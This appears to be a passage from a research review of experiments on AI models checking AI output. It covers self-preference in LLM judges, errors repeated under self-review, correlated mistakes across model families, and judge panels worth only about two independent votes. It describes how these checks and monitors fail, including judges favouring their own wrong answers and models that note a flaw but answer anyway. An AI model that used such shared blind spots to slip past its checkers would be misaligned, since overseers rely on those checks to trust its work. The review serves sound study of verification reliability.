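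Roytburg and colleagues argue that an estimate of quality is not enough to measure self-preference. A judge choosing between its own wrong answer and a correct one may not know enough to tell which is correct, and if it guesses, it will choose its own half the time even if it has no bias towards itself. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked the judge to choose again. They define self-preference as the increase in the judge's chance of choosing the wrong answer when that answer is its own.

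They applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. When they reran the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summary 49% of the time on one set of articles. It chose inferior summaries by other models about 67% of the time, so it was harder on itself than on others. (GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, after a small validation by humans.)

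Some of the preference remained after the control. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B was still 19 points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's. Larger models tended to show more of this remaining bias.

Most of the models in that study are now several generations old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 620 clinical questions that US physicians had asked. Every model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. To separate bias from quality, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each answer got from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven.

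Each of the eight models ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7, while the other judges gave them 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only about one place higher than the other judges did. It placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but that figure overstates its bias because the other judges also ranked Opus first.

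A confused judge could produce some of this effect without bias. If it ranked at random, it would place every answer in the middle on average, which is too high for a weak model's answers. Random ranking might contribute to the small excess of the two Qwen models, whose answers came last. It cannot explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because the other judges placed its answers near the middle.

Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers did not reduce the average excess, which was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on a subset of 200 questions. The models therefore seem to respond to something in the text. Koki Wataoka and colleagues had earlier found that judges favour text they find predictable, and a model's own writing is predictable to it. Style, formatting and shared ideas about what a good medical answer contains could all play a part. Physicians had not finished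 their blinded review, so it is unclear whether the models that wrote the answers ranked them more accurately than the other judges did.

Jin and colleagues tested whether such a preference explains why models accept their own errors. They gave the six models equal numbers of right and wrong answers, again without showing who wrote them. The models tended to favour their own answers in both groups, but on average this bias was 7 percentage points larger for wrong answers. A general preference for familiar text should raise acceptance of both, so it probably isn't the whole explanation. But the evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the average difference ran from 2 to 12 points, the models varied widely, and in two of the six the bias was larger for right answers.

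### Making the same mistake again

Jin and colleagues had models retry questions they had answered wrongly, without showing them their first answers, so the models had no earlier text to favor or treat leniently. In 79.0% of cases, the second answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. In a separate analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only 8.3% of the second attempts were correct.

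Yes-or-no questions, on which two wrong answers must match, do not explain this, because the models recovered even less often on open questions (7.3% of second attempts were right) than on yes-or-no questions (13.9%). In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these questions have a difficulty, θ, close to 1.

The trivia experiment had a similar result. Kumaran and colleagues sometimes replaced the model's answer with a wrong one it had not given. Gemma was better at rejecting these substitutes than its own errors, even when the substitutes were plausible. This makes sense, since its own error was the answer it had originally rated most likely.

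If a checker keeps making the same mistake, asking it more often should not help much, and two experiments support this. Jin and colleagues took a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks, and the models still accepted 76% of wrong answers across the two datasets tested. Pandit and colleagues had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20B mark mathematical steps quickly and combined up to 16 verdicts by majority, but this brought no meaningful improvement. Letting the same model reason longer before giving a single verdict raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100. The measure penalises a checker that is good at accepting correct steps but poor at rejecting wrong ones, or the reverse.

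This does not prove that repeated mistakes cause the whole effect. Jin and colleagues leave the mechanism open and mention answer style as another possible cause. But a preference for familiar text cannot explain why a model goes wrong again when the text is hidden. For questions like these, the repeated mistake is the more serious problem, because neither starting a new session nor hiding who wrote the answer removes it. Using a different model as the checker might remove it, to the extent that the two models fail on different questions.

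### When a same-model check can work

Kumaran and colleagues found evidence that a model checking its work does more than rerun the process that produced the answer. They had Gemma always choose the most probable next word, so that a better second answer could not come from random sampling. Its accuracy still rose from 75.5% to 79.2% when it reviewed its answers and tried again.

Kumaran and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity just after it had finished an answer, and trained a simple classifier on it. The classifier predicted which wrong answers the model would later reject much more accurately than the model's stated confidence or the probabilities it had assigned to its words. They compare this to the difference between recall and recognition, as when someone can't remember a name but knows that the one they just said is wrong. The model often couldn't fix the errors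 it recognised. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about 28% to 40% of the time.

Jin and colleagues tried to improve the check by making the verdict depend on one observable fact. Their procedure, MirageCheck, re-examines only the answers that a model has accepted. Suppose the model looks at a chest X-ray and answers "pneumonia". MirageCheck has the model answer again without seeing the X-ray, and this time it answers "fluid around the lung".

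- **Contrast:** The model sees both answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would separate them, such as whether the angle between the lung and the diaphragm is sharp or blunted.
- **Measure:** In a fresh context, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer. It records what the image shows.
- **Bind:** The model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came first. It picks the answer that the observation supports.

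The acceptance stands only if the model picks "pneumonia". The second answer helps decide what to look for, but it does not count as a vote.

On one dataset, MirageCheck lowered false acceptance from 72% to 40% but raised false rejection from 15% to 31%. At these rates, given 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an ordinary self-check would accept 85 right and 72 wrong ones, while MirageCheck would accept 69 right and 40 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right would therefore rise from 54% to 63%. Across all five datasets, MirageCheck's false acceptance rate was 14.6 points lower than the strongest competing method's according to the paper's abstract, or 19.4 points lower according to its main results table.

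In the five-round loop, MirageCheck kept accuracy at about 41%, while ordinary self-checking let it fall to 38.6%. MirageCheck added almost nothing to the models' initial accuracy, and it needed about nine model requests per answer. The extra requests do not explain the improvement over ordinary self-checking, since on the same cases the vote over nine ordinary checks accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%.

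In a smaller experiment, Jin and colleagues tested how much a relevant fact helps models check claims. They asked five models to check whether a marked region lay left or right of the middle of an image, or above or below it, as claimed. The models gave a correct verdict 48% of the time without help, 57% when the request included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included a true but irrelevant coordinate. The relevant coordinate helped, but 43% of the verdicts were still wrong or unusable.

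Samanta and colleagues changed the way a model writes its reasoning, so that it can find the place where it went wrong. The model produces one step at a time, each with a single observation, calculation or deduction. It then judges the result. If it decides that the answer is wrong, it identifies the first faulty step, discards everything from there on and continues from the last sound one. Restarting from a point before the first error was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting from text that still contained it. (For this comparison, the location of the first error came from three Claude models, so it is an estimate.)

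The procedure worked well when an outside source told the models which answers were wrong. When the models had to judge for themselves, they corrected 10.8% of the wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. At these rates, the procedure raises accuracy only if more than about 27% of the initial answers are wrong. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it would correct about 1 answer in 100 and make between 3 and 4 wrong. A stronger model may judge its own answers better. The models in this study also became worse at recognising right answers in later rounds, which is a reason to limit the number of rounds.

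A model checking its own work can also find a problem and leave it out of the final answer. The test in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) includes 30 problems whose conditions contradict each other. Rejecting such a problem is a matter of validation, because no calculation can satisfy an impossible specification. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 and Claude Opus 4.8 only 7, although Opus had solved slightly more of the ordinary problems. Opus 4.8 had stated the contradiction in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those 8 it still gave numbers for the impossible case.

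Whenever the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to reject a flawed problem, they had still stated the flaw. After the researchers added a field to the required reply, both models rejected all the flawed problems, and so did Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 had not mentioned most of the flaws in the problems it failed to reject, so the new field may have prompted it to check for flaws as well as report them.

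## Experiments in which a different model does the checking

A second model does not share all the tendencies and knowledge gaps of the model it checks, and it may also be better or worse at the task. Most experiments on cross-model checks vary both the overlap in weaknesses and the checker's ability, so it is often hard to tell which made the check work.

### Checks within and across model families

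In the broadest comparison, Lu and colleagues collected answers from 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of tasks. They then had models reason in writing before judging the answers "correct" or "incorrect". Each checker judged its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy among accepted answers, was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training in reasoning reduced the gain from self-checks in two generations of Qwen models and raised their gain from checking other families' answers.

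One reason may be that newer models already check their work while writing it, which leaves fewer errors for a further self-check to catch. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Differences in difficulty could produce part of the same pattern, because a strong model's own errors are mostly on hard questions, while weaker models from other families make many errors that it can easily catch. Lu and colleagues also defined families loosely. They counted a model before and after its final training as two families, and their four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own larger model. Some of the cross-family pairs are therefore closely related, which probably makes checking across families look less useful than it is.

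To avoid relying on the labels, Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' answers were. They used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. Checkers accepted wrong answers more often when their own answers were more like the producer's. Across families, the gain fell as similarity rose.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar bias with a measure based on mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure compares their agreement with what their accuracy alone would produce:

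similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on the same wrong answer 1.3% of the time, or 65.3% in all. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.147 / 0.347, or 0.42. (The full version uses the probability a model gives to each option, which also captures how confident it is.)

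Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers to difficult questions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other developers, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Because a judge can favour another developer's model in this way, leaving its own answers out of a comparison does not remove the bias.

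### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random wrong answers |
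| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A buyer who chose these two because different companies made them would have gained almost no independence.

Two models from the same developer gave matching wrong answers more often than two from different developers, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and also found that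 more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

Faulty answer keys could explain some of the shared errors. If the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will be scored as making the same mistake, and this will happen most often to the most accurate models. The figures also come from multiple-choice tests, which leave much less room for different mistakes than a report or a program does.

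Shared errors distort a check in a predictable direction. Kim and colleagues used each developer's best model as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had given the same one. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, since they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had missed.

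### Why crossing families can change so little

Gorbett and colleagues asked whether choosing a checker from a different model family reduces the errors that both models accept. They compared 15 open-weight models of 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, drawn from five families, on true and false claims from five datasets.

With the classifiers behind the averages given earlier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

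The main reason is that a lower correlation reduces only the overlap beyond chance, which made up about half of the joint acceptances. The mix of models also contributed. Two families had only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average, which raised the error rate of the cross-family pairs. Without these two models, the second classifier gave 8.4% for both kinds of pair, while the first still gave 9.8% and 8.9%.

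These results seem to contradict the large benefit that Lu and colleagues found, but the experiments differ in several ways. Gorbett and colleagues had no same-model checks, so they compared checkers from the same family with checkers from other families. Lu and colleagues found the sharpest contrast between models checking their own answers and models checking answers from other families.

The measures also differ. Gorbett and colleagues divided the number of false claims that both models accepted by the number of all false claims, not by the number of the producer's errors. With error rates of about 21%, as in the comparison without the two single-member families, a second model would repeat roughly 46% of the first one's errors within a family and 43% across families. This difference is still small, so the choice of denominator cannot explain the conflict. But verifier gain also depends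 on the producer's error rate, so averages over different sets of producers can differ even if the overlap in errors is the same.

The difference in what the models judged probably matters more. A false claim from a dataset may be one that neither model would have made. The checkers in Lu and colleagues' experiment judged mistakes that another model had made, in that model's own words. A related model with similar training may be prone to the same mistake and may also accept it because of how it is worded. Gorbett and colleagues also switched off written reasoning, which Lu and colleagues required before each verdict.

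Both results can therefore be right. Checkers from other families did better on average when judging real answers, but family is a poor basis for choosing between two particular checkers. The range from 0.5% to 29% is a good reason to test the actual pair on a sample of work with known errors.

### Adding a second reviewer

A team that has reviewed a document once may have to choose between running the same model again and paying for another one. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared these options on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. Song ran 900 review sessions under ten conditions, with Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as reviewers. A program matched their findings to the planted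 errors.

One review by Claude in a fresh context and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh context, found 64, or 42.7%. Claude's first review found 56, so its second review added 8 and GPT-5.4's review added 29.

GPT-5.4 was also a stronger reviewer in this test. Its review on its own found 64 errors, while neither of Claude's other two fresh reviews found more than 37. It is therefore fairer to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, with one piece of work excluded because a session had failed. The difference of 4.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so mixing the models may have added nothing beyond GPT-5.4's ability.

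The reviewers also tended to miss the same errors. Claude's first review and GPT-5.4's had 65 missed errors in common, compared with about 54 if their misses had been unrelated. That corresponds to an error correlation of 0.31, close to what Gorbett and colleagues measured by a different method.

A different model did not help if it was weak. When reviewers saw the work without the original request, GPT-5.4 found 40% of the errors per review on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, Claude 27% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 24%. Outside reviewers also raised false alarms. Some reported that a feature or tool mentioned in the text did not exist, apparently because their training had not covered it.

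The study's results should be read with caution. Song is its only author, and 14 failed sessions and one whole run of self-reviews were excluded after an audit of the records. In that run, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. The remaining Claude reviews have no raw output to check either. Many of them were in English, but the matching program compared words with a Korean answer key, so it may have undercounted Claude's correct findings. When Song repeated the comparison on public data from 2024 models, the mixed pair found only 0.5 points more errors than two same-model reviews, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

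Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, separated the roles more cleanly. They gave 116 medium and hard programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer could not run code and had to return either the original program or a corrected one. Hidden tests checked whether the final program worked.

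| Writer | Solved without review | After review by Claude Opus 4.7 | After review by GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's results by 18.1 points, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's by 8.6, which suggests that using a different model as the reviewer was not what mattered most. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points by reviewing its own drafts, so most of the benefit of review did not require a second model. Claude's review led to only six more solved problems than that self-review.

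The best pairing, a draft by GPT-5.5 with a review by Claude, cost $0.44 per problem and solved 89.7%, while Claude working alone cost $0.23 and solved 91.4%. A team with both models would have done better to let Claude, the stronger model, write the programs. The experiment covers only two models and short contest problems. The reviewer also could not run its corrected program, which might have let it notice that the program no longer worked.

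### Disagreement as a warning signal

When a second model disagrees with the first, the disagreement can also trigger a review by a person or a more expensive check. This works without ground truth, because no one needs to know in advance which model is right.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested a cheap version. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so it can read another model's answer and measure how surprising each word is. In their example, Llama-3-8B states that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability, which marks the answer as suspect. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the score is

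surprise = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log p(token)),

where p(token) is the probability that the second model gives to each token after reading the question and the answer so far. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the surprise is 2. If it gives every token one in a hundred, the surprise is 100.

Gorbett and Jana scored such signals by the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and professional knowledge, the second model's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model helps most when the first is confident and wrong, because the first model's uncertainty is then too low to flag the error.

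How the second model is used makes a large difference. Gorbett and Jana compared three methods on pairs of models in which the checker was clearly more accurate.

| Method | MMLU | School mathematics problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read off the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Measure its surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Have it answer the question itself and compare | 0.76 | 0.90 |

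Asking the second model directly for a verdict did little better than guessing on MMLU. The models were small and answered immediately, so the result may not apply to a strong model that reasons first. Having the second model solve the problem separately worked best, and it keeps the first model's answer out of the second model's input. It takes more computation, though, because the second model has to write a full answer.

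This alarm stays silent when both models give the same wrong answer. For a checker that answers separately, the share of the producer's errors that raise no alarm is

(share on which the checker is also wrong) × (chance that the two wrong answers match).

If the checker is wrong on half of the producer's errors and the wrong answers match 60% of the time, as they did on Helm, 30% of the errors go undetected. If the wrong answers on the same test were random, 17% would go undetected. Gorbett and Jana found this weakness in one of the model pairs they tested. On trivia questions with a supporting text, they checked Mistral-7B's answers by measuring how improbable Qwen-7B, a model of nearly equal accuracy, rated them. This measure scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.85.

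So agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of the answers to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time, only slightly below the 52% for all questions. In a smaller exploratory comparison, GPT and two of three Claude models also gave the same confident wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

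The problem is harder to notice when there is no definite answer. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the reasons for students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, pairs of models scored 0.76 to 0.78, but each model scored only 0.52 to 0.60 against the consensus of two human raters. The raters had scored only about 0.59 with each other before they discussed their differences, so the human labels are partly a matter of judgement. Still, anyone who saw only the models' agreement would have overestimated the classification's reliability.

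On other tasks, leading models fail in different ways. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined models that check whether an AI agent's work meets a list of requirements. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 was too strict, treating optional conditions as mandatory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini became more lenient and Claude remained strict. Comparing the models' verdicts would expose many of these errors, but someone would still have to find out which model was right.

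### When to prefer a stronger checker to a more different one

The relation between error rates and correlation allows a rough comparison. Suppose a producer accepts 20% of false claims in some field and the two correlations measured by Gorbett and colleagues apply.

| Checker | Share of all false claims it accepts | Error correlation | Share of the producer's errors it passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
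| Equally good, same family | 20% | 0.36 | 49% |
| Equally good, other family | 20% | 0.26 | 41% |
| Weaker, other family | 30% | 0.26 | 54% |
| Stronger, same family | 10% | 0.36 | 32% |

Switching to a checker from a different model family helps if the new checker is as accurate as the old one, but in this example the advantage disappears once the new checker's error rate reaches about 26%. Halving the checker's error rate helps more than switching families, even if the more accurate checker comes from the producer's family. Stronger models tend to share more errors, but the correlation between the stronger checker's errors and the producer's would have to rise to 0.65, almost the highest value possible with these error rates, before it missed as many errors as a same-family checker with the original error rate.

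More capable checkers also raise fewer false alarms. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested two pairs of code reviewers, each made up of a stronger and a weaker model from the same family. In one pair, the stronger model wrongly rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the weaker one 18.6%. In the other, the figures were 9.4% and 18.4%. Checkers are improving quickly. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the share of bugs that AI review agents caught rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July. An old checker kept because it comes from another developer may soon miss more errors than its independence helps it catch.

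So a checker that is clearly better at the task is usually the right choice, even if it is related to the producer. Between checkers of similar ability, the more different one is probably the better choice. How much the checker's accuracy matters can also depend on the task. On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found no relation between the strength of the warning signal and how much more accurate the checker was than the producer. Models of similar size from different families gave some of the best results. On trivia questions, where a checker has to know the fact, the signal was better when the checker was much more accurate than the producer.

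Work by the best available model is the hardest to check, because there is no stronger model to check it. Claude Opus 4.7's programs did not improve when it reviewed them itself, and they got worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them, because GPT-5.5's corrections went straight into the final program. But GPT-5.5 also repaired three programs that Claude had got wrong. A team could keep the benefit of such a reviewer by treating its corrections as objections and running both versions against tests that neither model wrote.

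## Experiments with panels of judges and redundant programs

A team can ask several checkers and accept the majority's verdict, hoping that they will make different mistakes and outvote each other's errors. The Marquis de Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785. If nine judges each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, and that figure approaches 100% as more such judges join. Engineers hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on the answer.

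### The effective number of votes

One way to measure the loss from correlated errors is to ask how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. Suppose that n judges have the same error rate and that the errors of every two judges have correlation ρ. For each item, write 1 for a judge that errs and 0 for one that doesn't, then take the average over the panel. With independent judges, the variance of this average is 1/n of the variance for a single judge. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The panel's average therefore varies as much as the average of

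effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The statistician Leslie Kish developed this kind of correction for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers.

The effective number of votes is n when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. For any ρ in between, it stays below 1/ρ however many judges are added. With nine judges and ρ = 0.391, it is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18.

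| Judges, with ρ = 0.391 | Effective votes |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 2.52 |
| No limit | 2.56 |

*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made predictions about the same shares and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. Together, the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent models. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, whereas three independent models of the same accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time.

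### Nine judges worth about two votes

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each item, the models read two short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

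All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The models gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of such answers would have been wrong.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items. In a simulation that kept each judge's pattern of errors but made the judges independent, it was right on about 94%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, a team needs ground truth to know which judge is best. The average judge scored 67.5% on the first dataset, so the vote did protect against choosing a poor one.

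Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating their reliability from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap to independence on any dataset. Keeping only the best judge from each model family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between the two OpenAI models.

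These numbers are harder to interpret because Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which the human annotators disagreed most. The "correct" answer to such an item may be the choice of barely half the annotators, so nine models that all prefer another answer may share a defensible reading rather than a mistake. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the results, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. On a different test with fixed correct answers, in which the models chose the better of two responses, the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

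Kohli also estimated that differences in item difficulty, the explanation offered by Eckhardt and Lee's model, accounted for between 7% and 14% of the shortfall on the main dataset. But this estimate measures difficulty by how much people disagreed, and an item that people find easy may be hard for every model. All the tests also involved choosing from two or three answers, so the results may not apply to panels that review code or long reports.

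### Larger panels

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a much larger panel on the same kind of data. Their 32 judges were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges. The count depends on what the panel is for. When they measured how well the panel's votes reproduced the spread of opinion among human annotators, the panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

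Their most practical finding is that a panel can improve when less accurate judges replace redundant ones. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The removed judges were among the six most accurate but largely duplicated one another. The search for replacements needed human labels, so a team would have to repeat it on a labeled sample of its own work.

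In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues at Amazon (2026) built a panel of 21 judges by giving three different sets of instructions to each of seven models, all from different families. The judges checked 12,726 product descriptions, deciding for instance whether the text supported the claim that a laptop stand was silver. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.36, which makes the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average was 0.53 between judges using the same model with different instructions, and 0.34 between judges using different models.

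The correlation was close to Kohli's, but this panel was clearly more accurate than its best member, at 95.2% against 92.1%. Varying the models also helped more than varying the instructions. Three models with one set of instructions averaged 91.8%, while one model with three sets scored 89.9%.

Part of the panel's lead may come from how Scarinci and colleagues determined the correct labels. The product descriptions were synthetic, and each came with an intended label. The researchers accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, as it did for 89% of the items. An expert rechecked 400 of these and found 12 errors, none of them among the 100 unanimous verdicts in the sample. The method therefore counted some of the majority's mistakes as correct, but the sample suggests there were few. Unanimous verdicts seem to have been far more reliable here than in Kohli's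 experiment, perhaps because a product description usually makes the answer clear, such as whether a laptop stand is silver.

The effective number of votes is a poor predictor of how much a panel will help. It is calculated from pairs of judges, but the accuracy of a three-judge majority also depends on how often all three are right or wrong together, as *Unanimously Bullish* points out. It also averages over every item, but one judge's vote changes the result only when the others are evenly split.

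*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026) shows that an average such as the effective number of votes can fail to reflect a gain in accuracy. Seven language models judged 3,241 programs, and their majority was right on 82.4% of them. Shu then replaced one judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the available tests. The effective number of votes did not measurably change, but accuracy rose to 85.6% when the test result replaced a vote on the majority's side. All of the gain came from the 16% of programs on which the panel had split four to three, because changing one vote cannot overturn a majority of five to two.

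The test result alone would have been right 87.6% of the time, so adding the panel's votes lowered accuracy. The comparison favours the tests, because Shu used the full set of tests as the ground truth. Even so, a team with one clearly better checker should not give it only one vote among seven.

### A judge of a different kind

If language models share too many errors, a panel could include a judge that is not a conventional language model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It compared them with fast models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on work that people had already graded, such as essays and chatbot replies.

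The test covered the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident in each of seven sets of graded work. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%. For the Decider, the corresponding figures were 86.5% and 48%. Combining the judges' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

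The two kinds of judge may differ less than their outputs suggest. The Decider is a retrained version of Qwen, a language model, and its developers used an OpenAI model to label some of the training data. TypeSafe has not disclosed what data Jev was trained on. Some of the errors are also debatable. Where several people had graded the same work, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors.

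Another possible cause is the text of the grading criteria. All the judges read the same criteria, while the human graders had followed each dataset's original instructions. If the graders had conventions that the criteria left out, such as when to give the top mark, every judge would be wrong in the same direction. Rao and Callison-Burch consider this plausible for Jev and the language models, but did not test it by adding the missing conventions to the criteria.

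### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the founding experiment on redundant programs. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program was for an imaginary missile-defence system, and had to check simulated radar data against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor.

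Every program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities often failed together, so shared teaching cannot be the whole explanation. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by checking whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot to check for 180 degrees.

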